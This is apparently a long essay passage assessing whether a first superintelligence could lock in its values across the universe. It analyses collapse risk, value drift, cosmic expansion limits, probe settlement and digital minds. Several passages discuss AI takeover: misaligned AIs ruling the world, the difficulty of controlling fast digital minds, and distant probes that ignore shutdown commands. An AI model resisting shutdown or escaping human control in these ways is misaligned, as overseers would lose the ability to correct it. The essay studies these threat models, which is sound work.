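He argues that if each kind of future is equally likely now, whatever determines which one comes about will matter enormously, even if the result is the open one. But that importance doesn't make the scenario true. In an open world, creating the first superintelligence might have made later freedom possible, but later events would still decide what happened to the galaxies.

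### How small must the risk of collapse be?

Suppose that an institution has the same small chance *h* of collapsing every year. Its probability of lasting *T* years is

(1 − *h*)^*T* ≈ e^(−*hT*).

The chance of survival is even when *hT* equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. An institution therefore has an even chance of lasting a billion years if its yearly risk is about 7 in 10 billion, and a million years if the risk is about 7 in 10 million.

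Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century, or about one in a million per year. An institution with that yearly risk of failure would have an even chance of lasting about 700,000 years. Its chance of lasting a billion years would be e^(−1000), which is effectively zero. For an even chance of lasting that long, its total yearly risk from all causes, including war, sabotage and drift, would have to be about 1/1,400 as large.

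Nobody could confirm such a low risk just by watching. If an institution survived for 10,000 years, we could only conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that its yearly risk was below about 3 in 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must be more than 400,000 times lower. The institution's members would therefore need some other reason for confidence, such as a detailed understanding of how its agents worked.

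The risk may also fall over time. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a government that first secures its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. The paper calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 27 such periods, the government would have lasted more than a billion years. With a 10 per cent chance of failure in each period, its chance of surviving all 27 would be 0.9²⁷, or about 6 per cent. If the chance of failure instead started at 10 per cent and halved each time, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of passing a billion years, and further periods would hardly reduce it. So the total risk in each period has to shrink even as the periods get longer, and fast enough for all the risks to add up to a limited sum.

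Uncertainty about the yearly risk also raises an institution's chance of lasting. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or practically zero. The average is one in two million, and an institution with that constant risk would almost certainly not last a billion years. But you should still give the institution about a 50 per cent chance, because it will almost certainly last if the risk is practically zero. This makes the longest forecasts in *AGI and Lock-in* more plausible. The paper puts the probability that a society could be stable for a trillion years at 20 per cent or more, and above 50 per cent if no aliens interfere. Even then, the society would end when it ran out of usable energy, or if some unforeseen physical event affected the whole universe.

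A lock-in could begin so gradually that nobody could say when it started. An institution might start by making war impossible, spend centuries deciding on its values, and become less likely to change them with each decade. A lock-in might also start very early, and its decisive moment might even be the 1787 Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia. Forethought suggests that the American founders may have shaped the far future, if the United States leads in superintelligence and builds lasting AI institutions on liberal ideas.

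Karnofsky gives a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. An open society keeps having chances to become locked in, while a locked-in society may never open up again. But if locked-in societies do occasionally open up, this reasoning doesn't favour whoever achieves the first lock-in. Suppose an open world has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of becoming locked in, and a locked-in world has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of opening up. Such a world would be locked in 99.9 per cent of the time, but over a billion years it would go through about a thousand separate lock-ins, each possibly with different values.

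### Will competition keep changing values?

Agriculture spread without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each acre, outnumbered the hunter-gatherers and took their land. Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Digital minds could evolve particularly fast because employers could copy and modify the most productive ones. These minds might come to value only work, or even stop having conscious experiences if consciousness gave them no economic advantage.

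Competition doesn't have to harm agents' values in this way if they can compete without changing what they want. An agent that loves leisure can work as hard as its rivals for a thousand years and enjoy the proceeds afterwards. Christiano, in *decoupling deliberation from competition*, hopes that loyal AIs could earn money, fight and provide protection for people while those people took their time to decide what they valued. Their conclusions would then depend very little on who was winning the competition.

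Keeping the same goals for that long is difficult because it takes effort and can slow an agent's growth. An agent that insists on successors with exactly its own values has to check every new design, and may hesitate to copy itself or send out distant colonies, while one that only wants powerful successors can skip most of the checking. Suppose that strict agents increase their resources by 10 per cent a year and lax ones by 11 per cent, and that each group starts with half the total. The strict group's share falls to 29 per cent after a century and about 1 per cent after five centuries.

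The lax agents' original values still don't win. If 2 per cent of these agents' resources pass each year to successors with different values, the resources that still serve the original values grow by less than 9 per cent a year, more slowly than the strict agents' resources. The winners are a changing mixture of values that nobody started with. Extreme laxity would fail too, because an agent whose successors had nothing in common with it would leave no lineage for competition to favour. But if the most successful level of strictness is less than perfect, values will keep changing. Some people who make this argument on online forums put the chance that competition will shape values indefinitely at more than 30 per cent, though they stress that they are unsure.

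One objection is that future AIs might have a separate goal component that they could copy unchanged from one version to the next. Nobody yet knows how to build a powerful AI with such a component, and copying code labelled "goals" wouldn't guarantee that the new system understood it the same way or acted on it. The objection would succeed if AIs could easily redesign themselves to have a goal component that carried over reliably.

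Another objection comes from mathematical results about coherent choice. An agent with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards, so competition should favour agents that consistently maximise something. A consistent agent would normally protect its goals, because a successor with different goals wouldn't pursue them. But an agent can consistently aim to have many powerful successors of various kinds. That goal is easier to pass on than most, because a wide range of successors will satisfy it.

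Some people expect a singleton to end the competition. Others reply that its departments and agents would still compete with one another, that it might decay from within if it suppressed all rivalry, and that it might be unable to govern settlers who left at close to the speed of light. The point about departments is not very convincing if the singleton can use the methods in *AGI and Lock-in*. A department can win a larger budget, but it can't gradually develop new values if the centre keeps resetting its staff. The argument from competition is much stronger in a world with many independent powers.

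Assadi names three things that could stop an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, and a large advantage for defenders, which would let each community ignore its competitors. Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could avoid such a future without at least one of them. If each had an even chance of appearing, given that the earlier ones had not, the chance that none would appear would be 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. To dismiss the danger, someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

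Early choices could still leave traces in a competitive world. Animals have features that their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years ago, despite harsh competition ever since. The layout of the human skeleton, for example, comes partly from early fish. The first superintelligence might similarly influence its distant successors without determining what they do.

### Aligning the next version

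A superintelligence that wants to improve itself has the same problem as AI developers today, because it must build something more capable than itself that has the same goals. If its makers failed to give it the goals they intended, it has evidence that the problem is hard. It could avoid this by making only exact copies of itself, but they would be no more capable than it is.

An intelligence explosion would involve many redesigns in a short time. If there were 20, each with a 95 per cent chance of preserving the goals, the goals would have about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving them all. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a chance of about 99.5 per cent at each redesign. Careful testing might achieve this, but a rival seven weeks behind could use the testing time to catch up. The rapid improvement that supports premise 2 therefore makes premise 4 less likely.

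A superintelligence might be far better than humans at this kind of work, and if it thought a thousand times as fast, it could do several centuries of research in a few months. It might also wait until it had no rivals. Finnveden and his co-authors say that a dominant institution could solve an easier version of the problem, because it could ban competing AIs, make do with human-level agents and spend years studying one design. But a superintelligence would have those advantages only after it had defeated its rivals. By then it might be the twentieth version of the system, and it would preserve whatever goals that version had.

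If alignment is too hard for humans to solve in time, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AIs to rule the world.

### Would reflection lead to the same values?

Goals might also change because their holders thought about them. Assadi considers the possibility that political disagreements are mostly about facts, such as which policies reduce poverty, and would shrink as the social sciences improved. There might also be objective moral facts, which people would discover in the same way they discover facts about physics. Finnveden and his co-authors add that most humans might end up with fairly similar ideas about what is good if they thought for long enough.

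If all reflective minds arrived at the same values, it would matter much less which superintelligence came first, because systems with different starting goals would eventually treat the galaxies in much the same way. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that its claim about locking in a wide variety of values would then hold only for institutions that refused to keep doing philosophy.

An AI could also discover a moral truth without caring about it. A machine built to count blades of grass might work out that suffering is bad and go on counting, because its goals don't include responding to moral facts. Its goals could converge with anyone else's only if it were willing to revise them, and an AI that guards against value drift has a strong reason not to revise its goals.

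People might also prevent further reflection. *Persistent Path-Dependence* mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die, and asks whether moral progress works the same way. If so, it could stop once parents and companies can choose the beliefs of every new mind. A religious believer could also alter his own brain so that no evidence would shake his faith.

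How much this matters depends on how often people recover from bad ideas. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai said that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value, partly because competition has so far helped to eliminate societies that reason badly. Christiano guessed that the loss would be about 20 per cent, and attributed half of that to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. He thought the main danger from those mistakes was that people would ask their AIs to make a mistaken view permanent before they had time to abandon it.

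## Could one civilisation reach and hold the lightcone?

Even a superintelligence whose goals never changed could not rule most galaxies, because the expansion of the universe has already put them out of reach. Light keeps moving for ever, but the space ahead of it keeps growing, so each year it covers a smaller share of the distance between galaxies. Ord expects distances in the universe eventually to double about every 12 billion years. If they did so from now on, a signal would cross about 8.7 billion of today's light years in the first 12 billion years and half as many in each 12 billion years that followed as in the 12 billion before, so the total would never exceed 17.3 billion.

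In general, the farthest distance a signal sent now can cover, in today's light years, is

*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), from now to the infinite future,

where *c* is the speed of light and *a*(*t*) is the size of space compared with today. Expansion has not yet settled into steady doubling, and with the measured rate Ord gets 16.5 billion light years. This is the radius of the affectable universe, which holds fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies that people can observe in principle. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), such a limit exists only because the expansion is accelerating, and most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deepest pictures are already beyond it.

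About three galaxies become unreachable every year. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable. These losses are far too slow to favour the first superintelligence over the second. A rival that launched its ships seven weeks later would lose, on average, less than half a galaxy. The leader could keep the rival out only by stopping the launch or getting to the galaxies first.

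All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Physicists describe dark energy by *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if the density never changes. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the reachable region is still finite. At −1/3 or above, the limit on travel disappears, and Heyl's *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* reaches the same conclusion. Below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

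Recent measurements have made it less certain that dark energy has a constant density. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports results from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies. DESI's first three years of data differ from the constant-density model by 2.3 standard deviations, or by 2.8 to 4.2 when combined with other evidence, including exploding stars. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reports that a new catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also suggests that dark energy is changing. But Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) says another result this year moved part of the evidence back towards a constant density. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) mentions a remote possibility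 that the universe will stop expanding and collapse, which would set a deadline for any plan to settle it. DESI's full analysis is due in 2027.

### Sending probes to every galaxy

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilisation able to use most of the Sun's output would need only a few hours to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. It assumes that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can.

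Each probe would carry a self-replicating machine that would land on an asteroid or planet in the target galaxy, build a factory from local material, and make more probes for that galaxy's other stars. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree, so Armstrong and Sandberg think 30 grams is a reasonable weight for the machine, including its AI. They also consider a much more cautious design from 1980, which would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to copy itself.

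The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors made out of Mercury. Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, mine rock and metal, and launch the material into orbit around the Sun. New collectors would beam power back to the mines, so each round of building would be larger than the last. If it took five years to turn rock into working collectors, the robots would use up the whole planet in about 31 years.

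Magnetic guns would then fire the probes, which would carry only the fuel they needed to stop. The fuel determines how fast they can go, because a faster probe needs much more of it to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg compare three kinds of braking rocket:

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
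| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

With the 500-ton machine, the times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years. Even the fastest probes reach far fewer than 20 billion galaxies, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright ones. Their probes also coast, so the expansion of the universe gradually slows them. A ship that stopped and accelerated again along the way could go up to twice as far.

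Dismantling Mercury is much less certain than some of the other steps. Critics on online forums have pointed out that it would produce an enormous amount of heat. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the energy lifts material off the planet and the rest goes into processing it or is wasted. Most of the mass would leave in the last four years. If even a tenth of the energy not used for lifting heated the planet, its surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate the heat away. If the robots took 12,000 years instead, the same heat could escape from a surface at about 1,000 kelvin, but the delay would put about 36,000 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach. The robots could also leave most of Mercury alone, since a swarm that caught a millionth of the Sun's light could power the fusion launch in about 700 years.

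Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest part of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to set out for each of the farthest galaxies for one to survive, and round this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as many dangerous grains, each of those galaxies would need more than 700 trillion probes. At 80 per cent of light speed, the same formula would require at most about 1,000 probes per galaxy even with that much dust, but the launch would take about four months instead of six hours.

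The first superintelligence might well be able to send probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies, but it would not necessarily arrive first, because over millions of light years a small advantage in speed matters more than a long head start. Suppose it launched at 80 per cent of light speed and a rival launched a century later at 99 per cent. The rival would overtake it about 420 years after its own launch, long before either had left the Milky Way.

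### Out of contact

A probe in another galaxy can't get instructions from home in any useful time. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is about 50 million light years away, so a colony there would wait at least 100 million years for an answer to a question, and most colonies would never get one.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many messages can pass between a new colony and its home galaxy before expansion separates them. If settlers spread outwards at a fraction *v* of light speed, the share of the settled volume from which at least *n* messages can pass back and forth is

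1 / (1 + *vn*)³.

If a civilisation expands at near light speed (*v* ≈ 1), only one colony in eight could report home that it had been founded (*n* = 1), and only one in 27 could also receive a reply (*n* = 2). Slower expansion keeps a larger share of the colonies in touch but reaches far fewer galaxies. At 26 per cent of light speed, half the colonies could report home, but the civilisation would fill less than 2 per cent of the affectable universe. Even NGC 300, a large galaxy just outside the Local Group, could exchange at most about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way before the end of time.

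The home galaxy could keep broadcasting to colonies that could no longer reply, but fewer of them would receive each new message. Ord's figures for delayed departures also apply to radio signals. An order sent a billion years from now could reach only about 80 per cent of the galaxies that one sent today could reach, and an order sent in 10 billion years only about 20 per cent.

These limits matter even if the superintelligence tries to follow the current wishes of living people, because it could do so only near Earth. A colony in a distant galaxy would have to act on what people wanted when the last message to reach it left Earth, so later generations on Earth would have no influence there. The probes could carry the information needed to grow humans on arrival, and the colony could then consult those people instead.

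Whether a civilisation like this is a singleton depends on what counts as a single decision-making agency. A government doesn't make decisions for provinces that can't report to it or receive its orders. Bostrom allows for many singletons out of one another's reach, so the settled universe could have one in each isolated group of galaxies. They might all descend from the same machine and have the same goals.

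Identical copies of a superintelligence will make the same decisions without consulting one another only if their circumstances are the same. This weakens the argument, which a defender of the scenario could make, that such copies amount to one agency. Two copies of a chess program running on unconnected computers will play different games if their opponents make different moves. Similarly, one copy of a superintelligence might find its galaxy full of life while another found only dust and rock, and a rule such as "protect living things" would lead them to build very different civilisations. The copies could no longer revise their shared policy together.

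The scenario could still hold without a cosmic singleton if the copies keep their original goals. Suppose there are a million isolated colonies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of abandoning those goals. About 10,000 would probably abandon them. One set of goals could therefore plausibly prevail in nearly all the settled galaxies, but almost certainly not in every one. If the copies shared a hidden flaw, however, they might all go wrong in the same way, with nobody left to correct them.

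Sending probes straight from home helps preserve the original goals because it takes fewer generations of copying. Settlers who hopped from one galaxy to the next might go through thousands of generations, each of which could change its goals. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, two or three generations are enough to reach every star. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of keeping the previous one's goals, a colony would have a 97 per cent chance of still having the original goals after three generations, and about a 0.004 per cent chance after 1,000.

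Ord divides the future into an era of connection and an era of isolation, which starts about 150 billion years from now. During the first era, a war or a dangerous ideology can spread from one group of galaxies to another, but neighbouring groups can also help repair the damage. During the second, neither disasters nor anything else can spread between groups, so a civilisation would have to settle its colonies' direction before they lost contact.

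A civilisation might instead try to gather its galaxies together before cosmic expansion separated them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that it could collect 35 per cent of the reachable mass and would use up the rest in moving it. A stricter calculation, for colonists who travel out at light speed and have more expansion to overcome on the way back, gives 7.7 per cent. Moving whole galaxies is far more speculative than sending probes to them. If it worked, the civilisation could stay in contact with all its territory, but would lose most of the mass it had reached.

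### Is the region empty?

Another civilisation may already hold some of these galaxies or reach them first. MacAskill's personal judgement is that there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our region of the universe, but formal models support a very wide range of answers.

People usually estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying best guesses for the number of habitable planets, the chance that life starts on one, the chance that it becomes intelligent, and so on. This can make the galaxy seem crowded when it may well be empty. Suppose that the Milky Way has 10 billion suitable planets, and that the chance of a civilisation on each is equally likely to be one in a billion or practically zero. The average number of civilisations is five, but there is a 50 per cent chance that there are none.

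*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord, 2018) therefore replaced each best guess with a range of possible values. According to *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020), about 30 per cent of the combinations of values drawn from published estimates left humanity alone in the Milky Way. The 2018 paper also includes a model that reflects how little scientists know about the origin of life. Given that nobody has detected aliens, this model puts the chance that humanity is alone at 53 to 99.6 per cent for the Milky Way and 39 to 85 per cent for the observable universe.

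In De Visscher's own model, the chance that the observable universe contains no detectable intelligence depends heavily on how likely life is to start. That chance was about 0.1 per cent with a fairly narrow range of values for the likelihood of life starting, and about 70 per cent when the range included extremely low values. In both versions, an observer would be more likely to detect artificial intelligence than biological intelligence. This is weaker support for the scenario than it seems, because the model counts a region as dominated by AI if it contains any AI, however many biological civilisations it also contains.

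We see no sign of aliens, which is some evidence against expanding civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed could have reached Earth by now from 388 million galaxies. If no probes set out from any of them, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one galaxy in 130 million had produced such a civilisation by then. But that rate would still allow about 150 of them in the affectable universe. The calculation also overstates the evidence, because if aliens had taken over the Earth long ago, there would probably be no humans to notice.

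Fast settlers would also be hard to detect in advance. Ord explains that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would be halfway to Earth before astronomers could detect it. One spreading at close to the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as its light did.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) argues that humans have appeared surprisingly early. If intelligent life has to pass through *n* very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet completes them in time *t* grows roughly as *tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to complete them. Some small stars will burn for trillions of years, so we would expect most civilisations to appear long after ours. The paper suggests that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers, which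 would explain why humans appeared so early.

Their model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, how often expanding civilisations appear, and how fast they spread. Their estimates imply that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually control 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and one that started from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In that case, a superintelligence from Earth would get at most about 0.15 per cent of the affectable universe, and the future of the rest would depend on other civilisations' transitions.

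This conclusion depends on humans really being early. De Visscher cites research by Manasvi Lingam and Abraham Loeb suggesting that planets around small stars may often lose their atmospheres. If few of those planets can support life, humans appeared at a fairly ordinary time, and we don't need a deadline to explain why they appeared when they did.

### Would it want to expand?

The sky might also look empty because advanced civilisations prefer to stay at home. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps taking new territory, with a "city-state", which makes better use of what it has. As in his paper with Bradbury, Ćirković doubts that minds running on computers would keep the biological drive to expand. A compact civilisation also avoids long communication delays and has plenty of energy nearby. Stars convert less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable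 energy, and Ćirković says the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) summarises the transcension hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations may move inwards, towards ever denser and more efficient computing.

Armstrong and Sandberg object that such explanations must hold for every civilisation and every group within it. Even if a billion groups stay at home, one religious sect that decides to fill the universe will fill it. But this objection is less convincing if premise 3 is true, because a singleton could stop the sect from leaving. A superintelligence with no rivals might be free to stay at home.

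A civilisation might leave nearly every star untouched and still control what happened around it by sending probes to stop others from expanding. Rebels who left with the same top speed as their pursuers would never be caught, so the surest way to keep control would be to get everywhere first. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that wait unobtrusively in every galaxy and act only if somebody breaks the rules. The same probes could keep out aliens. Even Ćirković's city-states would send out probes to watch the rest of the galaxy, and arming them would be a fairly small step.

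Another reason to expand is to collect resources for use at home. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its own planet could use distant matter to build better computers and stronger defences. Olson points out that it would gain nothing from galaxies that could never send anything back. If it expanded at close to light speed, these would make up seven-eighths of the volume it could settle, so it would probably leave them alone. A superintelligence that wanted something to exist everywhere, such as happy minds or paperclips, would have a reason to keep expanding. Expansion could also continue after the original goals had disappeared, if each colony found its own reasons to settle the next galaxy. Premise 5 would then be partly true, since the superintelligence's descendants would fill the universe but would not be carrying out its plans.

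A civilisation might also claim its resources and then wait. The universe is getting colder, and by the formula Ćirković and Bradbury use, the same energy allows more computing at lower temperatures. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, or sleeping through the present hot period, so that they can do about 10³⁰ times as much computing later. They would still have a reason to secure matter now, because the expansion of the universe will carry most of it out of reach.

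Charles Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019 that this misapplies the physics. A computer has to dispose of the disorder it produces, but it can use any nearby system that is not yet fully disordered, not just the background radiation of space. The universe has plenty of such systems. Erasing one bit of information then uses up one bit of order, whatever the background temperature, so waiting brings no advantage. If they are right, sleeping civilisations can't explain the silence, and a superintelligence from Earth would have one less reason to wait.

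Ivliev, an independent researcher, thinks that civilisations with self-sustaining industry in space would expand, but so quietly that we might not notice. He imagines 10-kilogram probes that travel at 1 per cent of light speed. Each would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth receives in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one a year could send a probe to each of about 10,000 nearby star systems in 10,000 years. If each probe built two or three more, there could be a million to a billion probes within a few million years. They would store scientific records and genomes, watch for danger, and use very little energy.

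Ivliev infers that no old civilisation within reach of the solar system has got this far, since at least a few of its probes should be here. That is hard to check because nobody has searched the asteroids for 10-kilogram objects. He also says the home civilisation would keep the power to shut down each probe. It could do this among nearby stars, but a command would take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, and a probe that had changed its goals might ignore it.

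Slow expansion would also give up nearly all of the affectable universe. The volume a civilisation can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed, so at 1 per cent of light speed it could reach only about a millionth of the affectable universe, or some 20,000 galaxies. Anyone who could travel faster, including a later superintelligence from Earth, could take the rest.

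## Would biological life stop mattering?

A superintelligence could settle a billion galaxies and still obey people on Earth. Premise 6 is that it would not obey them, and that organisms would be too few to matter much. How much influence people could keep depends partly on how brains compare with computers.

### Can slow owners control fast minds?

A processor's clock ticks billions of times a second, while a neuron seldom fires more than a few hundred times. From this, Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times as fast as people, and perhaps millions, if they had enough hardware. The range is wide because nobody knows how many ticks a humanlike thought would take. For a digital mind thinking a thousand times as fast as a person, waiting a week for a human committee to approve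 a plan would be like waiting 19 years.

A person also takes nine months to be born and about 20 years to learn a profession. An employer could copy a trained digital mind as fast as hardware became available and replace it with a newer version the same day. Shulman and Bostrom forecast that the hardware for a digital mind will become much cheaper than keeping a human brain and body alive. But if eight advanced chips do as much computing as one brain, they still need a few kilowatts to do what the brain does on about 20 watts.

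People can keep control of things that are faster than they are. A pension fund can own a trading firm whose computers make thousands of decisions a second, because courts enforce the fund's claim and the computers have no plans of their own. Human owners of a digital economy would need similar protection, but digital voters who had copied themselves into a majority could repeal it. They could also exhaust the welfare system. If a government paid ten billion people a basic income of $20,000 a year each, and a trillion digital minds gained an equal claim on the same fund, each payment would fall to about $198. That might keep a digital mind running, but it wouldn't feed a person.

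Shulman and Bostrom think rules on copying could prevent some of this without treating digital minds worse than people. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would limit how many they made. Anyone who copied themselves might likewise have to share one vote with their copies.

Someone would have to enforce laws of this kind for as long as digital minds exist. One proposal is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and will design successors that want the same. Loyalty to humans, like any other goal, would then have to survive every redesign. If premise 4 is true, and a superintelligence can preserve its goals for a billion years, it could also preserve the goal of obeying living people for that long.

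Many people would object to designing minds so that they agree to serve. Shulman and Bostrom expect much more opposition to parents who alter their children's genes to ensure that they respect their elders than to parents who teach them to. They also compare human privileges in a digital society with the protection that people give to the British Royal Family and to white rhinos, which, like gorillas, have no influence over the people who protect them.

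### Could people keep up by changing themselves?

Organisms might keep their influence by becoming superintelligent. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce expects people to edit their own genes, grow extra brain tissue and connect their brains to computers. Each improvement would help them design the next, so biological humanity would be the "driving force" of the intelligence explosion.

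Pearce admits that changes to inherited genes would take hundreds or thousands of years to add up, because each round needs a new generation. He puts more hope in altering the genes of living adults, but one of his examples shows how complicated this could get. Mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learn faster and also seem to feel more pain. Someone who wanted to learn faster might alter a second gene to dull the pain, and would have to check how the two changes affected each other and everything else. Pearce says proper trials of such changes in people would take decades.

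AI developers can test a new model in weeks. Even if each round of human enhancement took only a year to test, 20 rounds would take 20 years, while an intelligence explosion in software might be over in one year. Enhanced people could probably keep up only if governments slowed AI development or if AI did most of the biological research for them. Brain implants would be quicker to improve, but if they did 99 per cent of a person's thinking, they might also determine what the person did, even though the person would still be an organism.

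### How many minds would be digital?

A computer in space needs power, spare parts and a way to get rid of heat. People need those things too, along with air, water, farms, shielding from radiation and probably some substitute for gravity. A superintelligence that wanted as many minds as possible would therefore have good reason to build computers.

Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many minds of each kind could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumes it has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, there would be 10²³ people. If computers around each star performed 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needed 10¹⁷, the number of digital minds would be

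10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸,

or a million billion for every biological human.

Much of this difference comes from the assumption that people would live around other stars only about as densely as they now live around the Sun. If energy were the only limit, computers would have a much smaller advantage. Bostrom's figures imply 10²⁵ digital minds around each star, which for a star like the Sun leaves about 38 watts each. A human body uses about 100 watts, and crops turn perhaps 1 per cent of sunlight into food, so a person needs about 10,000 watts of sunlight. The Sun could therefore feed about 4 × 10²² people, or one for every 260 or so digital minds it could power.

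Building materials would make a larger difference. If an orbiting habitat needed 1,000 tonnes for each inhabitant, the material in Mercury could house about 3 × 10¹⁷ people. A computer of the same mass that ran 10²⁵ minds would need 33 grams per mind. Digital minds would then outnumber people by about 30 million to one. That ratio is far lower than a million billion to one, but people would still be a tiny minority.

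These comparisons only make sense for minds. The Earth has around 10³⁰ bacteria, and they would outnumber the digital minds around 100,000 stars.

In *Does digital or "traditional" sentience dominate in expectation?*, Vinding doubts that most future minds will be digital. He agrees that most will probably be artificial, but says they might run on living neurons, on hardware that imitates neurons more closely than today's chips, or on quantum computers not yet invented. Even if digital computers can be conscious, he says, it is a strong and specific claim that they will predominate over all the alternatives. He doubts just as much that most future minds will belong to organisms like those alive today.

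If the most common minds were brain tissue grown in factories, it would be unclear whether biological life had become a minority, because the cells would be alive but not part of any animal. Living tissue needs food and a steady temperature, so silicon would probably be cheaper for any job both could do. Factory-grown brains would be most likely to spread if only living cells could be conscious and whoever controlled the resources wanted conscious minds.

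### How much could one mind matter?

Some digital minds might each count for more morally than a human. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human can. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined "utility monsters" that gain so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to them.

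Speed and low energy use are two ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. A happy mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human mind would fit a thousand years of happiness into one calendar year. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

Digital minds might also have better experiences. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating can add nearly as many. Engineers could design minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human pain. They could also create minds that suffer intensely, by accident or out of cruelty, so a large digital population could contain far more suffering than the Earth ever has. Pearce thinks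 genetic engineering could make people much happier too, though altering a living brain would probably cost more than designing a new mind, and might change the person too much.

Some theories measure well-being by whether people get what they want. On these theories, the digital minds that take the fewest resources to satisfy would have very easy wishes. One might want only that at least 14 stars exist. Some philosophers would say that fulfilling such a wish does nobody any good, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that a theory can exclude it. They reply that designers could give digital minds ordinary wishes, such as friendship and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual worlds with few resources.

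The size of a mind might matter as well. If welfare grows more slowly with size than the resources needed to build a mind, the most efficient way to produce welfare is to create vast numbers of tiny minds. In that case, insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humans. If welfare grows faster than the resources needed, a few giant minds would be better. Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare grew faster than resources up to about our size and more slowly beyond it, which would be a surprising coincidence.

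### What if the machines feel nothing?

If only experience matters morally, none of this applies to minds that can't be conscious. A few organisms could then hold all the moral value in a universe full of highly intelligent machines. Some philosophers think an unconscious agent's wishes might matter too, so this conclusion depends on which view of ethics is right as well as on whether computers can be conscious.

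Pearce argues that digital computers have become much more intelligent without becoming conscious. He rejects the common assumption that consciousness appears once a system is clever enough. People's most intense experiences, such as agony and panic, evolved very early, while abstract thought evolved much later and hardly feels like anything. He thinks the separate bits in a computer can't combine into a unified experience, however many there are.

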